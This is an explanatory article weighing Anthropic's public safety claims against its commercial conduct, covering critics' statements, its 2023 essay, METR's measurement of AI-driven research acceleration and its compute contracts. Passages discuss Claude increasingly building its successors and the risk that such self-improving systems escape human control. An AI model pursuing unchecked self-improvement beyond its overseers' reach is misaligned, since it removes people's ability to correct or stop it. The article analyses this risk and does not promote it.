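# Anthropic's safety brand and its commercial conduct

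## What Anthropic says about itself and what critics charge

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The group had disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and commercialised models, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), and wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*,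 and the company ended its first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer that takes the dangers of AI most seriously. The term "safety brand" covers both that reputation and the statements the company makes to build it. Some of these statements are goals, such as the first of the five pillars in its October 2026 Public Benefit Report, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". In her foreword to the report, quoted by Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic "has a duty to ensure our models are robustly safe". Others are closer to promises. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Dario Amodei said that the company would control how fast it trains and releases its models and would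 take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", though this leaves the company to decide when it is confident enough.

Anthropic also builds frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability then available. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes a company "conquering the frontier while casting itself as the industry's moral conscience". Critics think the moral stance is marketing and that building frontier models contradicts it. Anthropic's leaders think they need to build frontier models to act on their moral concerns.

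### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published in November after the listing, Amodei (2026) explains why people who believe that AI could be catastrophic would build it. He starts by claiming that nobody should treat the size of the risk as fixed. Whether someone can use a model to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a careful company could make AI as a whole less dangerous than it would be without that company, provided competitors adopt its precautions.

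Amodei calls this spread the "race to the top" and describes several ways it happens. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals who want to hire them a reason to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. His main example is recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's hires came because the company was known for some good practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

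He writes that the race to the top is not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described something similar. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". Fortune (2026) reported that he attributed this to a belief among them that no rival would act as responsibly.

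Amodei concedes much of the difficulty himself. He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, because a leader can pull others upward harder, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still exert some pull, only less. Anthropic has at other times taken a starker position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of the company's conduct in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were literally true, caution could never justify giving up the lead. Amodei's footnote is more moderate, since it allows that a careful company could fall behind and still do some good.

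The theory depends on whether Anthropic improves rivals' practices more than it speeds up development. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", despite many mistakes, and says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The recruitment story is believable but supports only part of this. It is the chief executive's own account, and he names neither a practice nor a rival. It is also more plausible for some practices than for others, because a competitor can copy a published risk report fairly easily, but slowing development would mean giving up sales and position, and a few disappointed recruiters may not be enough to persuade it to do that. It is also hard to know whether anyone could test the comparison with a world without Anthropic.

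### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which consists of three sentences and a short preamble. Its central accusation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. The signatories charge that Anthropic is racing to build such systems first, even though it warns that they could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" but has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

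In the preamble, the signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are also racing toward superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence. They single out Anthropic because, they say, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political purposes. Pointing out that OpenAI or Google behaves no better therefore doesn't answer their criticism, though they also don't claim that Anthropic behaves worse.

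The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) based its accusation about pledges on a February 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on managing catastrophic risk. The change removed a commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready. CAIS also alleged that Anthropic had worked to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Its accusation about self-improvement drew on what the company tells investors. Mint reported that Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next. In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. *AISN #86*, an issue of the CAIS newsletter, contrasts Anthropic's warning that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control with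 its claim that faster development is "strengthening our leadership position".

Max Tegmark, one of the signatories and the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public, but "in private, they are pedal to the metal". Part of that contrast is wrong, because the "virtuous cycle" appears in a public filing, which also lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of advanced AI. The substance of his complaint still holds, because Anthropic tells investors that the process it warns the public about is an advantage.

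At least 80 people had signed the statement when The National reported on it, and CAIS soon counted more than 1,000. The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of groups that want to slow or stop AI development also signed, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, also counts open-source advocates and AI ethicists in the coalition. She quotes CAIS director Dan Hendrycks as saying that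 its members disagree on almost everything but recognise the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's campaign, but they cannot all share the same worry. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who signed, had said that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Soares considers that outcome a serious prospect. Verdon presumably does not object to racing as such, and the passages on power and regulation are more likely to have drawn him in. A few signatories also have related business interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Winning a Fields Medal also does not qualify someone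 to judge corporate conduct. Exame usefully observed that the document accuses the company over its posture and is not a technical test of its models. It provides no evidence about whether Claude is more or less safe to use than ChatGPT.

Soares, posting as So8res (2026), made a more demanding version of the argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He takes as given the leaders' view that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He has no confident answer on whether building the technology is moral on those terms, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary. He complains that Anthropic's leaders do not speak as if they had that duty. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed that AI could kill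 all humans, Soares writes, Amodei turned to arguing that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the statement. Its closest answer dates from September, after Coxon accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said that the company had always been open about AI's benefits and risks and had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", a comparison with competitors that the signatories had set aside. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology.

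Outsiders who reject the statement give different reasons. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, treats the quarrel as a fight between two factions that both want to take control of AI away from ordinary people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who posts as thezvi, thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires, a view that doesn't fit easily with either camp. CAIS says other AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic so little because many of them depend on money from the company's leadership and fear for future grants and jobs. If that is right, their silence is poor evidence that the company deserves its reputation.

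### An older objection

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* lists Amodei among the signatories. The people behind the statement mostly share Anthropic's idea of what safety is for, but another group of critics rejects that idea.

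Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic has fallen short since its first safety policy. In her view, the company focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from AI already in use, including ordinary chatbot errors. The news article that quotes her also reports misuse in fraud schemes, attempts to write malware and, according to cybersecurity researchers, a recent theft of Mexican government data with Claude's help. Khlaaf also thinks that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and is now dropping it because it no longer serves the company's interests.

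Critics made similar complaints about the 2023 warning. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said such talk misdirects public attention away from issues like data consent and false information. The linguist Emily Bender called it a "media stunt" that makes the technology look more powerful than it is.

Khlaaf disputes the content of Anthropic's promises, so her objection would stand even if the company had kept all of them. The misuse cases that the article cites alongside her criticism give it only limited support, because Anthropic does test its models for dangerous cyber capabilities. Her own example, everyday chatbot errors, supports it better. These errors do small harms to many people, and a policy written to prevent catastrophes will tend not to cover them.

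### What a gap between words and conduct can prove

Comparing what a company said with what it did can have four outcomes. A hypothetical carmaker that advertises itself as the safe choice can show how they differ.

- A promise broken: the carmaker promises that every model will pass an outside crash test before it goes on sale, and then sells one that never took the test.
- A promise openly revised: the carmaker announces in March that it will test only family cars from now on, and in June it sells an untested sports car. The June sale breaks no promise, although customers have learned something about how long the company's promises last.
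- Conduct in tension with a stated value: the carmaker says that it cares about pedestrians, without promising anything specific, and brings out a heavier car that injures them more badly.
- No conflict: critics complain that the cars are expensive, but the carmaker never said anything about price.

Dates and exact wording often show which of these applies. For instance, the signatories say Anthropic changed its pledges "quietly", which can be checked against the company's announcements. Anthropic's part in the race toward self-improving AI looks more like a tension than a broken promise, because warning of a danger is not the same as promising to avoid it.

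"Marketing" is a different charge because it is a claim about motive, that Anthropic talks about safety because it sells, and only for as long as it does. A gap between words and conduct is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with people who meant what they said and gave way under competition, or who sincerely believe that staying in front is the safest course. Hendrycks's phrase, a company that "convinces itself", describes self-deception, not a sales technique.

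One should expect the safety brand to make money whether Anthropic is sincere or cynical, so its commercial success doesn't settle the matter either. Amodei's theory requires that success, because rivals would have no reason to copy good practices that won Anthropic neither recruits nor customers.

Some direct evidence suggests that warnings about AI are sincere. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He had written that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. As Davis quotes him, Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence"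 (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend). Such an admission is unlikely to help sales. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their employees from discussing the subject, which would be odd if they were using fear to sell their products. This last argument is weaker than it looks, since a company that uses a message commercially also has reason to control who delivers it. All of this evidence concerns what individuals believe, not how the company decides what to publish and sell.

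Costly choices are better evidence, and Amodei listed some in reply to Calvin, including delaying a model called Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these carried a substantial cost, and repeats Amodei's remark that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A critic who always does so has a theory that no conduct could refute. Defenders can make the same mistake by explaining every profitable decision as a way to gain influence for safety. The best evidence would be an expensive precaution that no recruit, customer or journalist could have noticed, or internal records of how the company weighed such a precaution, but outsiders seldom see either.

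## From not pushing the frontier to leading it

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before it had any customers, and made the commercially costly choice to keep it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude did not reach the public until the following March. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) explains why the company waited and is the best published record of its views at the time on advancing AI capabilities.

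### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

In the essay, Anthropic divided its research into areas, one of which was "capabilities", work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. It wrote that it generally did not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even unpublished ones, and said it had begun to deploy the first Claude only once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller.

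This implies that Claude would have been ahead of anything the public could use in 2022, and that Anthropic saw that lead as a reason to wait. The lead had shrunk but not disappeared by the first release, so even that release may have moved the public frontier a little.

Anthropic also said it trained large models because some safety methods work only on them and some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. It described a trade-off between the risk that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies" and the risk that excessive caution leaves the most careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier". This is a good argument for staying near the frontier but a weak one for leading it, because a researcher could study most of the same problems on a model slightly weaker than the best. Leading requires a further argument, such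 as Amodei's later claim that a leader can do more to pull its rivals upward.

### What people say they heard in private

Some people understood Anthropic to have a firmer policy of deliberately staying a step behind. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter recalled an employee saying roughly that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, but "not at the actual front", to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter already doubted that this fitted the release of Claude, which seemed to be ahead of the public state of the art, but suggested that Claude might not be ahead of what rivals had in their labs.

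Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. This account comes from another forum writer, who raised it with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some of them said that it was never an explicit commitment, and at most something the company might have been trying to do a couple of years earlier. Critics who have collected such accounts say that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models.

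None of this is strong evidence. The first account paraphrases an unnamed employee, and the second reports what an investor believed without quoting the words that led him to believe it. But the accounts are consistent with each other and with the decision to hold back the first Claude, and the employees who denied a commitment conceded that something like it might once have guided the company. People at Anthropic probably said such things, though it is much less clear whether any of its leaders said them as a promise.

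### The investor deck and the later releases

In April 2023, a month after the essay, the news site TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck for Anthropic's Series C funding round. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company planned to build a "frontier model", tentatively called Claude-Next, that would be 10 times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and require a billion dollars in spending over 18 months. According to AIwire (2023), Anthropic also wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and told investors that "companies that train the best 2025/26" models would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI* described a commercial focus "on full display". All of these accounts rely on TechCrunch's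 reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

The plan for Claude-Next does not by itself contradict a policy of staying second, because a model 10 times as capable as the best of early 2023 could still have trailed its rivals by the time Anthropic finished it. The line about 2025 and 2026 is harder to reconcile with that policy, since a company that asks for billions on the argument that the leaders will become uncatchable is presumably not planning to come second. Either the employee in the forum thread was describing a policy that Anthropic was already abandoning, or Anthropic was giving different audiences different ideas of its strategy.

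In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on most of the standard tests for AI models. GPT-4 was a year old, and OpenAI may well have had something stronger in its labs. But among publicly available models, Anthropic now claimed a lead it had chosen not to take in 2022. Critics say this release ended the company's earlier restraint, and complain that Anthropic never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

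Anthropic has since treated being ahead as a selling point. Its Series H funding announcement quoted two investors: Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, who thought the company's momentum positioned it "to lead the next phase of AI innovation", and Marc Stad of Dragoneer, who said it was "helping pull forward this future". Anthropic chose to publish these statements, although Stad was praising it for roughly what it had said in 2023 it did not wish to do.

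How much Anthropic has sped up AI development is difficult to measure. The usual measure of the frontier is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A record score shows that a company had the best model by this measure on that date. Measuring how much the company sped up everyone else would also require knowing what OpenAI and Google would have released without it, and when.

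There is some evidence that the main push came from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures, which seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one. Epoch cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Still, Anthropic could have hastened the field without inventing the technique, by giving OpenAI a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

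### Claude's part in building Claude

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic also warned that using AI in AI research could create feedback loops that would make the arrival of very powerful systems "especially swift". It said it could already see the beginnings in code models that made researchers more productive and a training method that reduced the need for human feedback. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes how far the loop had come. Between 2021 and 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code and documents on laptops, like the staff of any technology company. They then began to copy short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. By the time the piece was published, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and dates "20XX?",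 Claude would continuously improve its own successors.

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains that the headline figure is the leadership's estimate and includes scripts and experimental code. In September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

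These shares are easy to misread, because a company where Claude writes nearly all the code might be only slightly faster than before if people still make every important decision. Output is a somewhat better guide to the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, but Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that a model called Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold, and the company thought the real figure was a bit lower.

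Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the total gain must be less than eightfold. He calculated that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output if each line was as good and as concise as before. He presents this as his own opinion, notes that colleagues disagree, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality and concision, since an agent that writes twice as many lines for the same job would inflate the count without adding any research.

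Anthropic calls this a "virtuous cycle" in its S-1, the filing for its share offering. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the idea was more than a sales argument until the company invited METR to study its internal data.

### METR's estimate of the pace

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the project, which ran inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

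METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. According to the long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, volumes of code, spending on agents and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

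The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

Based on benchmark data, interviews and surveys, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reported, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks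 less than others do.

The baseline is another weak point. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in work that is harder to check. METR also saw a possible error in the other direction, since automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

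METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic moves at twice its old speed, the 80% estimate implies that it would move at roughly 1.2 times its old speed without AI. People still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

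Employees gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who finishes the code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to run.

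Even so, the finding surprised close observers. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. One reason for the surprise is that outsiders had mostly seen released models. Thezvi writes that, based on those alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

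The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training was completed between July and October 2026. METR's data also include an "Unreleased 2022", which may well be the first Claude. Keeping a model inside the company slowed the spread of capabilities in 2022, when an unreleased model could do little to speed up research. In 2026, an unreleased model can help build the next one from the day its training ends, even if its release is delayed. To slow this progress, Anthropic would have to train less or use its models less in research, and it did delay some training in 2026.

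METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers cannot check it.

### What Anthropic kept out of public view

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely more on METR's judgement.

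Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a further analysis from Anthropic.

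His second reason is close to the 2023 essay, in which Anthropic said it kept capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress. The company gives much the same reason now. Keeping this research private is the part of the early policy that has survived best. It is also the easiest part for a company to keep, because firms ordinarily protect methods that put them ahead, and secrecy can slow rivals without slowing Anthropic.

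The secrecy is harder to defend where it left the public with a more reassuring account than the one Anthropic gave privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 with the private version it gave METR. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

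Taken literally, the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company had a reason to think was generous. But a reader who saw "not yet" could not know how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

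The difference mattered because a speed-up of this size can set off warnings in Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR (2026) had already reviewed the February edition of the risk report in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It particularly criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, and thought the company had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation.

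Anthropic deserves some credit for this being known, because it let outsiders see unreleased models and did not stop them from publishing an unflattering comparison just before the largest share offering on record. Its motive is hard to judge, however, since investors may well have welcomed the news that the company was moving twice as fast.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

The company's defenders can reply, as the employees in the forum story did, that nobody promised to stay off the frontier. The published texts support them, and on the wording alone, Claude 3 Opus broke no public promise. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it "generally" did not publish capabilities work, did not "wish" to advance progress, and "aimed" to be thoughtful about demonstrations. None of these statements sets a limit that a later release could exceed. Its firmest wording was that it must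 make "every effort" to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but even this leaves Anthropic to decide which technologies are dangerous and how much effort is enough.

The reply is less convincing against the complaint that Anthropic changed direction without saying so. In 2022 Anthropic treated being ahead of the public state of the art as a reason to hold a model back. By 2026 it was telling investors that faster development strengthened its leadership position. ChatGPT gave Anthropic an obvious reason to change its mind, since holding back Claude no longer kept capable chatbots from the public. But a company that asks for trust because it is candid about AI might have been expected to say when and why it stopped seeing a lead as something to avoid.

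In a more demanding passage of the essay, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe, and wrote that it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the right course could include "halting AI progress in the meantime". Following this would require more caution than companies competing for the lead ordinarily show. Some critics go too far in calling it a commitment that Anthropic has broken, because acting as though something may be true is different from acting as though it is. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that the company still lacks the evidence it would need to drop the assumption.

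Amodei could say that he met part of this standard on 12 September 2026, when he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR was working inside Anthropic at the time and measuring a pace about twice that of the period before October 2025. Amodei was asking for a joint slowdown, so he did not break his word by continuing while others did. But his call shows that he thought the pace itself, which Anthropic was helping to set, had become a danger.

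The private assurances would change the verdict only for those who received them. If one of Anthropic's leaders told an investor or a recruit that the company would not advance the frontier, and that person invested or joined because of it, then Anthropic broke a promise to that person. An email from the time or a first-hand account from Moskovitz could establish this, but a second-hand report of his belief cannot.

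## Compute contracts and revenue targets

In December 2025 Amodei told Fortune that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because revenue brings in money and a data center loses it. Fortune (2026) recalled the remark when Anthropic first filed for its share offering. Within a year the company had far more revenue, but it had also signed some of the largest compute commitments on record, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over years, often whether or not the company uses it. These contracts matter to the safety brand because a company with such large bills may find it expensive to slow down.

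### Who is owed what

Reuters described a confidential draft of the S-1 on 29 September 2026. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The terms below come from the October version, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

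| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
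| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for such a breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Yes for $34.9 billion, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time; the rest only for such a breach or missed delivery dates |
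| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits such a breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

"At least" means a minimum that Anthropic owes even if it uses less. The company wrote in the draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". "Up to" means a maximum, and SpaceXAI's is the least certain figure among the big contracts because either side can end the deal.

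That ceiling also rose quickly. The investment firm InterCapital put it at $45 billion around the time of the first confidential filing, and it was $84.5 billion in the September draft and $120.5 billion in the October filing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic made these agreements with SpaceX between May and October, so it was still adding capacity after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. He had asked for slower improvement in what models can do, not for less computing, but the two are hard to separate.

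### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing, and news organisations added up the contracts themselves. Their totals ranged from $417 billion to $807 billion, mostly because they counted different things.

Reuters' figure of $518 billion is the easiest to reconstruct. It equals the sum of the September amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and AMD. Reuters called it a minimum, but the sum reaches $518 billion only if SpaceXAI's amount is counted at its maximum. The amounts for the four companies other than SpaceXAI and AMD make up about 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

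The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covers cloud computing agreements and so apparently leaves out the Broadcom leases. Bloomberg counted $417 billion in agreements made since the end of 2025. Fortune added the $125–150 billion estimate for later TPUs to that and got $542–567 billion. UA.News, relaying Fortune, wrongly says Anthropic had signed the $417 billion by the end of 2025, when it had only about $55 billion in purchase commitments and about $50 billion in leases that had not yet begun. Tom's Hardware added every line of the table, mixing minimums, ceilings and estimates, and got $782–807 billion. MarketWatch also reached $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that figure as fixed liabilities.

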